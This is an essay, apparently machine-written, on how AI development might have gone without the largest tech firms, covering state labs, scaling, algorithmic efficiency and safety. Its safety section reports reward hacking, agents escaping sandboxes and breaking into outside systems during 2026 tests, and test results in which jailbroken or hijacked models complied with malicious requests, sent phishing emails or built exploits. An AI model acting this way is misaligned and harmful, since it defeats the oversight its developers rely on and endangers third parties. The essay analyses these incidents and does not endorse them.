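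The Manhattan Project is also evidence that a state can lead without waiting for a company. In 1941 a British committee of physicists reported that a bomb was feasible and estimated how much uranium it would need. The American government feared that Germany would build one first. In 2019, by contrast, no similar committee told governments that a very large language model would be powerful, and no enemy was known to be building one.

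### China's state laboratories

China came closest to a government-built equivalent of GPT-3. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that Chinese organisations produced a notable fraction of the large models built outside industry, and that state-sponsored laboratories there give researchers unusually generous funding and compute.

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen published PanGu-α with Huawei in April 2021, only 11 months after GPT-3. Its largest version had 200 billion weights, and the team trained it on 2,048 of Huawei's own chips, so it did not depend on Nvidia. But the team used only about 40 billion tokens, a small fraction of GPT-3's total, and less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute. That June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced Wu Dao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as GPT-3. Only some of those weights were active for each token, and BAAI published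 too little evidence to show that the model was better than GPT-3.

These laboratories may have mattered more for the people they trained. Tang Jie, who led Wu Dao, also helped found Zhipu, and Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, worked on both Wu Dao and a Huawei model. Without the large American firms, these researchers might have been among the first to build something like GPT-3. But both laboratories used Google's Transformer, and the PanGu-α paper cites GPT-3 as its example.

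Chinese governments now act mainly as investors, using guidance funds to put public money into companies alongside private investors. One academic study estimates that government funds invested $184 billion in AI companies, broadly defined, between 2000 and 2023. A national AI fund set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), about as much as the four largest American hyperscalers will spend every four days in 2026. A much larger fund, with 344 billion yuan, supports chipmaking.

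The results of Chinese AI companies don't show that state funding was decisive. Zhipu took investment from several city governments, but DeepSeek was funded by a hedge fund's profits. State funding has probably done more for chips, where private investors faced long delays and American export controls, than for language models.

### Programmes elsewhere

The United States started the Genesis Mission by presidential order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which combines government data, supercomputers and AI to speed up scientific research. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* calls it an "all-of-government approach". The department announced about $320 million of investments in the mission's first weeks, less than a thousandth of what the four companies plan to spend on AI in 2026. The department's largest planned computer, with 100,000 Nvidia chips,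 is a joint project with Nvidia and Oracle.

American officials don't claim to be competing with the companies. FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda* quotes Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, as saying that the agency will be "priced out" of the highest end of computing. The agency hopes to give researchers machines one level below that, close enough that promising ideas can move up to the largest systems. NSF has since announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional computing hubs. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that partners could pool resources to reach a scale that "no federal program" could achieve alone.

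In February 2025 the European Commission proposed €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and by June it had received 76 expressions of interest. Companies would provide much of the money. Europe's existing public machines are far smaller. France's Jean Zay supercomputer has 1,456 H100 chips and about 2,250 older ones after its latest extension, according to CNRS. Together, these chips have about a thousandth of the capacity OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Germany's Jupiter, which opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 newer Nvidia chips and cost around €500 million.

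Abu Dhabi has the best record of any small state. A government institute there released Falcon 180B in September 2023, having trained it on 4,096 A100 chips with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. It was probably the strongest open-weight model at the time, somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But the institute had rented the chips from Amazon. Its Falcon-H1 of 2025 has 34 billion weights and was trained on about 18 trillion tokens, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), so it took almost the same amount of compute to train as Falcon 180B. Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia have since put more effort into huge data centres, often for American customers. OpenAI is to use the first part of a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

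South Korea's government chose to pay companies to build national models. In August 2025 it picked five teams, with a budget of about 530 billion won ($380 million), mostly for chips and data, and asked them to reach 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. In January 2026 it dropped two teams, including that of the internet company Naver. Naver was dropped because it had used part of Alibaba's Qwen in a model that was supposed to be independent, even though it was an experienced developer and had been one of the first companies to follow GPT-3 with a large language model of its own. The programme has helped to support the country's AI industry. Stanford HAI counts five notable South Korean models in 2025, more than any country except the United States and China, although companies such as LG had started building models before the programme began.

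Many governments have instead adapted a company's model. Singapore's SEA-LION project trained Meta's Llama on a further 200 billion tokens, many of them in South-East Asian languages, and then trained it to follow instructions. This took about 76,000 chip-hours, a small fraction of what Olmo 3 needed, and would cost around $150,000 at $2 an hour. Adapting a model this way is a sensible use of public money only if someone else pays to train the original.

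### Did states need to lead?

Almost all of these programmes began after a company had demonstrated what AI could do. BigScience applied for its computing time nine months after GPT-3 came out, and the Swiss initiative behind Apertus started a year after ChatGPT. South Korea's earlier AI plan is an even clearer example, because the government promised 1 trillion won for AI research in March 2016, two days after the end of the match in which DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go.

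Governments invested heavily in AI before there was a commercial success to copy. Japan spent about $400 million on its Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992, hoping to build computers that reasoned with logical rules. The American military responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which cost about $1 billion over ten years. Neither came near its main goals. Both followed the expert opinion of the time and relied mostly on rules written by people rather than on neural networks, the method that eventually worked.

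Public money also supported neural networks, on a much smaller scale. From 2004, a Canadian research institute funded mainly by governments spent well under a million dollars a year on a programme led by Geoffrey Hinton. Public funders could keep supporting an unpopular idea because it cost little, but giving it a whole supercomputer would have taken computing time from hundreds of other researchers. Even the language model BLOOM got only 384 of the more than 3,100 graphics chips in Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

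Defenders of the public sector reply that governments had no need to lead while companies were paying. Governments often fund projects that companies won't. The United States started the Human Genome Project in 1990 with a planned budget of $3 billion, eight years before a private rival appeared. European governments paid for most of the Large Hadron Collider, which no company would have built. If Google and Microsoft had not funded AI, public agencies might have spent more on it.

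This is hard to test because companies have funded AI research ever since neural networks began to work well. The closest thing to a test came in 2018 and 2019, when no company had yet trained anything close to GPT-3. Researchers were already training neural networks on Summit, a US government supercomputer, but none of them proposed a model of that size. The genome and collider projects also had large groups of scientists who agreed on what they wanted to build and lobbied for it together, while AI researchers had no such agreement. When an American task force asked for $2.6 billion for a national AI research resource in January 2023, it wanted to share the computers among many users, even though ChatGPT had already shown what one very large model could do.

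The argument that governments could replace the largest technology firms is more convincing if the firms disappeared today than if they had never existed, because governments would already know that the technology works, and many would consider it important for defence. The American and Chinese governments could each pay for a frontier AI developer and hire experienced staff. The main delay would come from agreeing on a budget and restarting the data centres, which might take a year or two.

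In the early-removal scenario, a national laboratory or a Chinese state institute could plausibly have trained something like GPT-3 by the mid-2020s. Researchers would have had to work up to it through smaller models, as companies did, but with less money and more competition for machine time. A model like GPT-4, with about 60 times the compute, would have needed a political decision. Rivalry between the United States and China might have prompted that decision soon after the first striking result, perhaps in secret. Without that rivalry, governments could have kept dividing supercomputer time among users for many years.

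## Would AI have depended as much on scale?

AI would probably have come to depend on large amounts of computing power even without today's largest firms, but it would have taken longer. Methods that improve with more computing power outperformed other approaches in speech recognition and chess before Google existed, and the Transformer's advantage over older language models grows with computing power. The firms mainly affected the pace, because they increased their spending much faster than chips got cheaper.

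### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that use a lot of computation end up beating methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will stay the same. On that assumption, the main way to improve a program is to add their own knowledge to it, which helps at first. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes theirs. Sutton thinks search and learning are two kinds of method that can make use of more computation almost without limit.

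The computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 searched through huge numbers of moves, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of chess. Twenty years later, a Go program succeeded by combining search with learning from games against itself. In a speech recognition contest sponsored in the 1970s by DARPA, the American military's research agency, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes.

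IBM built the chess computer, the military paid for the speech contest, and a university group trained AlexNet, so the pattern doesn't come from the preferences of today's firms. But Sutton chose the cases himself, all of them had a clear winner, and he doesn't count expensive projects that failed.

His argument also depends on computation getting cheaper, whereas the computation used to train leading models grew mostly because companies spent more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites 4.1-fold annual growth in the training compute of notable models. At that rate, compute grows 1.3 million-fold in ten years, but the paper puts the gain from better hardware over the same period at only 32-fold.

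By outside estimates, training AlexNet took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Ten years later, the same money would have bought about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than half of what all the experiments for the original Transformer took. On a fixed budget, compute would have taken about four years to grow as much as it actually grew in one. This case is pessimistic, because somebody would surely have raised budgets a little even without the large firms. Still, the bitter lesson is a much better reason to expect large-scale methods to win eventually than to expect GPT-3 by the early 2020s.

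### Scale as a choice

The journalist Karen Hao disagrees that scale had to become AI's dominant approach. Her book *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on some 300 interviews with about 260 people, according to Hendrix's *Decolonizing the Future*. In an interview with Kimball, she describes "scale at all costs" as one particular path that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took. According to the summary of another interview, Tech Won't Save Us' *We All Suffer from OpenAI's Pursuit of Scale w/ Karen Hao*, the field lost valuable research into more inventive systems because of this pursuit.

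One of Hao's examples of a different path is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand. It built speech recognition for the Māori language from about 300 hours of speech that volunteers recorded for the project. It started from free software that Mozilla had based on a method from Baidu. A small organisation can evidently do useful work without a data centre, at least on one well-chosen task and with a published method to start from.

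The AI Now Institute argues that the rule "more data and compute give better results" strengthened the few companies that already controlled data, compute and the routes to customers. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute, had made a similar case in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021). A company with data centres benefits if the winning method needs them, so it has a reason to fund and publicise that method.

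This explains why the firms liked scale, but they could also have been right about it. The early history also fits the argument poorly. Google hesitated even though it had more to gain from scale than almost anyone, while OpenAI, which rented its computers, made the first large bet on it.

One of the institute's own examples supports Sutton. The institute concludes from the American military's failed Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s that the advances people wanted depended on more computing power and data, not on a scientific revolution. If so, a state project with no cloud business to promote also needed scale.

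The institute also cites a survey, published in March 2025, in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. But a method can fall short of general intelligence and still work better than every alternative tried so far.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker (2020), then a researcher at Google, gave a reason to doubt that the best method wins. She coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades. Researchers knew how to train them by the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the work, while rule-based AI had its own programming languages and even its own computers. Graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once,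 later gave neural networks the advantage.

Capsule networks may be a more recent example of an idea held back by the available hardware. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google published a version in 2017 in which small groups of artificial neurons represent an object's position and orientation. The group had plenty of chips, since Google was one of the best-equipped companies in the world, but the operations this version requires ran poorly on both graphics chips and Google's TPUs.

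Gamers paid for the graphics chips that revived neural networks, so neural networks would have won this part of the hardware lottery without the largest firms. Those firms had more influence on later chips. Google designed TPUs for the networks it was already using, and Nvidia added circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers, the main operation in those networks. As Computer Architecture Today points out, an unusual idea that needs other operations is now unlikely to succeed. Without these specialised chips, unusual methods would have been at less of a disadvantage, though everything would have run more slowly. Hooker herself thinks it is hard to work out what would have happened with different hardware.

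### Where did the efficiency gains come from?

Gundlach and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether scale favoured the Transformer. They measure compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute an old method needs to match a new one. If the old method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a certain score and the new one needs 250, the gain is 4. If the old method needs 100,000 units to reach a higher score and the new one needs 10,000, the gain is 10. An innovation whose gain changes with scale in this way is called scale-dependent.

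An earlier study by Anson Ho and others estimated that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the methods responsible. They took a small Transformer, swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the individual gains were less than twofold.

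They also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before 2017, which updates a running memory as it reads. At this small scale, all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Including generous published estimates for things they hadn't tested, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which is still 290 times too small.

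They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. Some of a language model's error is unavoidable because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable, so they subtracted an estimate of it. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a remaining error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. By their fitted curves, when a Transformer gets 10 times more compute, an LSTM needs about 24 times more to keep up. A Transformer without the main improvements made after 2017 scaled almost as well as a modern one, so the advantage came with the basic design.

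Finally, they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400 (3,360 before rounding)

The 352 is the gain from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. The 3.7 comes from dividing compute better between model size and data. OpenAI's scaling laws of 2020 had put too much into size, and DeepMind corrected them in 2022. Everything else contributes 2.6. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two make up 88% of the total:

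ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

This leaves a 6.5-fold gap with the earlier estimate of 22,000. They suggest that better data and many small innovations may explain the gap. The earlier estimate may also be too high. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that it could be off by a factor of about ten, because the developers with the most compute also tend to have the best methods.

The small-scale results are solid, but the large-scale ones are extrapolated from models with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, thousands of times smaller than GPT-3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the method, as used in an earlier version of the work, as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". Changing the difference between the two curves' slopes by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs,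 because nobody has spent years learning how to train very large ones.

### What would a field with fewer chips have noticed?

With less compute, researchers would have had less reason to prefer the Transformer. According to the fitted curves, an LSTM using the same compute as the Transformer that reached a remaining error of 2.5 would have reached about 3.1. A specialist would have noticed that difference, but it is unlikely to have persuaded anyone to build a data centre. The correction to the scaling laws would have mattered even less, since the two ways of dividing compute work about equally well at around 10²⁰ operations.

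But anyone who did scale up would have found a much larger advantage. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, considers a world in which nobody had found the Transformer by 2026. It argues that even a badly built Transformer would then be obviously better than an LSTM, perhaps by 100 times instead of 1,000. More compute makes such an idea easier to recognise, so it is unlikely to remain undiscovered for long.

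Better methods would have helped mainly developers who could afford to scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ training operations, better methods may have improved efficiency by only about 20 times, less than better hardware did over ten years. A developer that kept the same modern design and bought more chips would appear to gain 63% in efficiency every year compared with an LSTM, but nothing compared with an ordinary Transformer. So if compute had grown more slowly, much of what people call algorithmic progress would have been slower too, even with the same inventions.

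Forethought roughly estimates, from the earlier version of the study, that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven if compute had been fixed at 10¹⁸ operations. Most of that slower gain comes from a single change, the switch to the Transformer.

Better data would have been easier to get. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text made training 12 times more efficient, while the newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Most of the collections are selections from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web, and choosing good text takes far fewer chips than training a leading model on it. A field without the largest firms could have made much of this progress.

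Patel and Han think the design work mattered mainly because it stopped very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything. Without the large firms, researchers might have become very good at choosing text for small models and learned much less about keeping a huge run stable.

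### Did companies choose the research agenda?

The firms could also have steered the field by influencing what researchers cared about. In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) analysed highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and identified 67 values that researchers used to justify or praise their own work. Performance was the most common, followed by building on past work, generalisation and efficiency. In a version of the study that Birhane and several co-authors published in 2022, only 15% of the 100 papers linked the project to a need in society, and the papers' ties to technology companies and elite universities had grown closer over the decade.

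Better performance usually means a higher score on a standard test, and more compute can raise that score. A field that values performance above all will therefore tend to reward whoever has the most chips. The effect can also reinforce itself. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes how a fashionable method attracts more people to adjust and improve it, which raises its scores and makes its popularity seem justified.

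It is much harder to tell whether companies caused this. They may have drawn researchers toward expensive methods or hired people who already preferred those methods. The second explanation is at least partly true, because deep learning specialists were the academics most likely to leave for industry. Choosing papers by citations also favours firms that release usable models with their papers.

Joel Klinger and colleagues found in 2020 that research involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic research and concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and compute. Their comparison can't show whether companies influenced what researchers worked on or hired people who already worked on those topics. Miserocchi and colleagues used a better method, following the same researchers before and after they joined a company. They found a shift in top-cited papers toward AI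 and away from the rest of computer science. This hints at company influence, but some of the researchers may have moved because they already wanted to change topic.

Researchers were competing for benchmark scores before today's largest technology firms became dominant. DARPA ran a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, and academics created the ImageNet contest that AlexNet won. Without the firms, researchers would probably still have chased higher scores, but with less money to spend on each attempt.

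### Which rivals had a fair chance?

If relying on scale was a choice rather than a necessity, some other approach should have been able to do as well with similar support. The alternatives have had very different opportunities to show whether they could.

Japan and the United States spent heavily on AI built from hand-written rules in the 1980s. Cyc, an American project begun in 1984, collected tens of millions of statements about everyday life but never produced anything like general common sense. Its main bottleneck was the labour of writing the rules, which more chips would not have removed, even though computers were slow at the time.

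Large firms did back recurrent networks at first. Google used LSTMs in the translation system it launched in 2016 and trained them on 96 graphics chips for about six days. After the Transformer appeared, developers mostly stopped enlarging recurrent networks. The best evidence that they stopped too soon comes from Mamba, a design introduced by two academics in 2023 that also carries a running memory. In 2024, Nvidia tested versions with 8 billion weights, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models were worse than a Transformer at tasks such as copying from a long text, but a hybrid with a few attention layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

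This suggests that the field neglected a useful idea for several years. But the hybrid needed just as much training, and Nvidia had to supply the chips for the test, so the result doesn't suggest a way to avoid scale.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) names text diffusion as another approach that the focus on Transformers may have held back. A text diffusion model starts with hidden or scrambled words and fills in many of them at once over several passes. In 2025, researchers at Renmin University of China and the company Ant Group trained one called LLaDA, with 8 billion weights, on 2.3 trillion tokens. In their own tests, it performed about as well as a Llama model of the same size. But LLaDA still uses a Transformer and only replaces the usual method of predicting one word after another. Training it took about 10²³ operations, a third as many as training GPT-3.

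Capsule networks and methods that would need chips nobody has built never got a comparable test, so nobody can rule out that one of them would have worked better. The strongest evidence that AI could have depended less on scale comes from specialised systems such as AlphaFold 2, which needed far less compute than GPT-3. A field with less money might well have built more of these systems, but they would have been separate tools, and no one has shown that such tools could together replace a general language model.

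### Doing more with fewer chips

Hooker has since gone further and argued that scaling is losing its power. According to a summary of her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, small models such as Meta's Llama 3 8B now outperform far larger ones, including BLOOM and Falcon 180B. But small models are not always cheap to train. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 8B:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

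Llama 3 8B took nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, so comparing the two shows little about scale. The comparison with Falcon is more impressive, since Llama 3 8B took only about a fifth as much compute. Epoch AI also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. However, some of that data comes from stronger models, which had to be trained first.

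Chinese developers have had the strongest reason to economise. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, counts DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention among the larger recent changes in design. An ordinary Transformer stores a long list of numbers for every earlier token as it generates text. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version and recovers what it needs. The company reported that its V2 model of May 2024 needed 93% less of this storage than its previous large model and cost 42.5% less to train. The training saving came mostly from using only some of the model's weights for each token.

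Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, started with even fewer resources. Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, and several others developed it in 2024, largely in a public competition to train a small model as fast as possible on one machine with eight H100 chips. Moonshot, a company with many more chips, then showed that Muon was worth using on much larger models. It reported that Muon needed only about half as much compute as the usual method, and used it for Kimi K2.

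Both companies used their savings to scale up. DeepSeek's V3 came out seven months after V2, with almost three times as many weights and about three times the training compute.

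## Would the safety gaps have been the same?

Other developers would probably have left many of the same safety gaps. Nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably do what its developer intends, and competition gives almost every developer a reason to hurry. But some developers take far more care than others, and by most measures the companies best placed to replace today's leaders take less care.

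### Causes that any developer would share

Nobody writes a language model's behaviour line by line, and researchers can't yet tell from its weights what it will do in an unfamiliar situation. A university or a ministry that trained the same kind of network would have the same problem.

One well-known result is reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, using the game's points as its reward. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets, and outscored human players without finishing the race. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, finds the same problem in technical papers from Chinese laboratories. Alibaba's Qwen team has called reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimisation towards an imperfect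 objective".

OpenAI and Alibaba have different owners and answer to different governments, so it is hard to blame reward hacking on either company's culture. However, they use similar training methods. A field that had relied less on reinforcement learning would probably have had less reward hacking, but also weaker agents.

Competition affects most developers too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The four companies had very different founders, so their movement in the same direction suggests a common pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is weakening before governments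 have put anything durable in its place.

Testing also costs money, and much of the cost is the same for a small developer as for a large one. If a thorough set of safety tests cost $10 million, that would be almost a tenth of Z.ai's 2025 revenue of $105 million, but only about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the third quarter of 2026. A field of small companies would therefore have had more trouble paying for tests, unless they shared the cost or a government paid.

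Other causes depend on the developer. Founders who expect AI to be dangerous may hire people to look for dangers. A company that publishes its weights gives up most of its control over how people use them. A developer that courts can fine or regulators can inspect has reasons for caution that a secret military laboratory lacks.

### Similar accidents at four companies

In 2026, agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each reached outside systems without authorisation during tests. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from other computers, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts other developers' models. OpenAI identified reward hacking as a main cause, since the agents were trying to complete an assigned task.

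Four companies with different histories had the same kind of failure within a year, which suggests a shared cause. However, several of the tests involved the same contractor, which weakens this evidence. If the contractor set up its test environments badly, those incidents reflect one mistake rather than several. Without the largest firms, this problem might have been worse, since small developers would probably have outsourced more of their testing.

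Chinese laboratories provide a partial check. According to Colville, their papers describe agents that used network connections left open in their sandboxes and sometimes crashed their developers' own systems. None reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing an incident in somebody else's systems. The Chinese agents may have been less capable, or the companies may have left out the worst cases.

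We know about the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents largely because the companies disclosed them, and no comprehensive federal law required them to. The number of known incidents therefore depends on how candid companies are as well as how safe their systems are. If a less candid company had led the field, the public might have heard of fewer incidents even if more had happened.

### A model of the race

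*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of how competition can reduce precautions. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

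A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival builds a safe system first, the team values that at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, the most capable team possible only ties with the least capable team if it takes full precautions and the other takes none.

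Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If there are n teams and one of them lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each race it takes from a rival this way is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

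s × e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

At this point no team can do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. More teams make things worse here because each has a smaller chance of winning, and so less to lose by taking a risk.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses s = Δ/e, also capped at 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it were more careful, the runner-up would have a reason to take fewer precautions and overtake it.

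The table applies these formulas with μ at 1. It gives the probability of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity e | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 companies | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 companies | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 10 companies | 0.5 | 80% | 83% | 82% |
| 2 hostile states | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Replacing three large companies with ten small ones raises the risk in all three cases. If the small companies were also more alike, for example because they all rented the same chips and used the same published methods, μ would be lower. At a μ of 0.5, ten companies have a risk of about 90% whatever they know. Removing one of the three large companies lowers the risk, but replacing all three with two hostile states raises it, even though there are fewer teams.

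In the model, more knowledge usually increases the risk. But the table shows that when enmity is low, the risk can be lower if teams know everyone's capabilities than if each knows only its own. Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If μ is 8, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from about 0.4% with three teams to 0.2% with ten. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are ten teams.

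Today's race is closest to the last column, because developers publish test scores and outsiders compare them. On those scores, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were almost level in early 2026. The model implies that such a close race is the most dangerous kind, and that the three companies would have taken more care if one had been far ahead.

However, the percentages are not forecasts. The model treats all teams as equally hostile and draws their capabilities from the same range, whereas ten start-ups would probably be weaker than three giants. It also has one race with one winner, while real companies release new models every few months and can learn from small accidents. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* objects that teams may need some kinds of safety to make their systems work in the real world. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, so competition can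 reward reliability, but it gives companies less reason to take precautions that mainly protect people who aren't customers.

### Are small developers more careful?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, graded nine companies in July 2026. It collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from public documents and a survey of the companies, up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. An F counts as 0 and an A+ as 4.3.

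| Company | Score | Overall | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | C− | D− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F |
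| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose founders worried about AI risk from the start, average 2.3. The other large firms (Meta, Alibaba and xAI) average 0.9, and the smaller companies (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) average 0.6. So founders' beliefs seem to matter more than size, at least in this small group. But a founder's concern doesn't guarantee a good grade. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he feared AI, and his company xAI got an F.

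The leaders would look less impressive if documents were given less weight. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, and four more concern safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangers a company will test for and how it will respond. Z.ai and Alibaba have published no safety framework, yet both scored higher than Meta on current harms and not far below OpenAI.

The Future of Life Institute tells four companies to publish a full framework and lists this among the improvements that take "relatively modest effort", so a company could raise its grade fairly easily by writing one. The institute criticizes the leading companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker. Its experts also care about extreme risks, so unsurprisingly they prefer companies whose founders do too.

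The index gives mixed evidence on the effect of regulation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The institute attributes much of Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative. But Mistral came last, even though it is based in the EU, which has an unusually strict AI law. Laws seem to get companies to put their policies in writing, but it is harder to tell how much else they change.

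A different index puts small companies near the top. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, including their training data, risk tests and rules for users. IBM came first with 95, followed by two small companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, and the three averaged 78. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the middle group, which averaged 36. Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15.

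The three leaders mostly sell to businesses, which may ask more questions than people using a free chatbot. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies focused on business customers earned around five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they build their models. A market of many small companies could be more open than today's if they sold mainly to hospitals and banks. Publishing weights doesn't guarantee this openness, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all do so but averaged only 30 points.

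This index rewards paperwork even more directly, because companies earn points for disclosing their practices, whether or not those practices are good. A company can earn a point by publishing risk thresholds that are far too lax. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. That rise may be weak evidence of how AI21 tests its models, although disclosure at least gives outsiders something to check.

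Large companies have also become less forthcoming. Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's fell by 14. The average fell from 58 to about 41, but this may be partly because the index added new indicators and companies.

### How Chinese models behave in tests

Tests of models show more about practice than documents do. CAISI, the US government centre that measured DeepSeek's lag, has also tested how easily people can misuse Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around a model's refusals. American reference models answered 8%.

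CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. On average, DeepSeek's agents were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow the hidden instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulated environment.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better the following summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. When an automated system designed new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved building working exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions more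 often than American models did.

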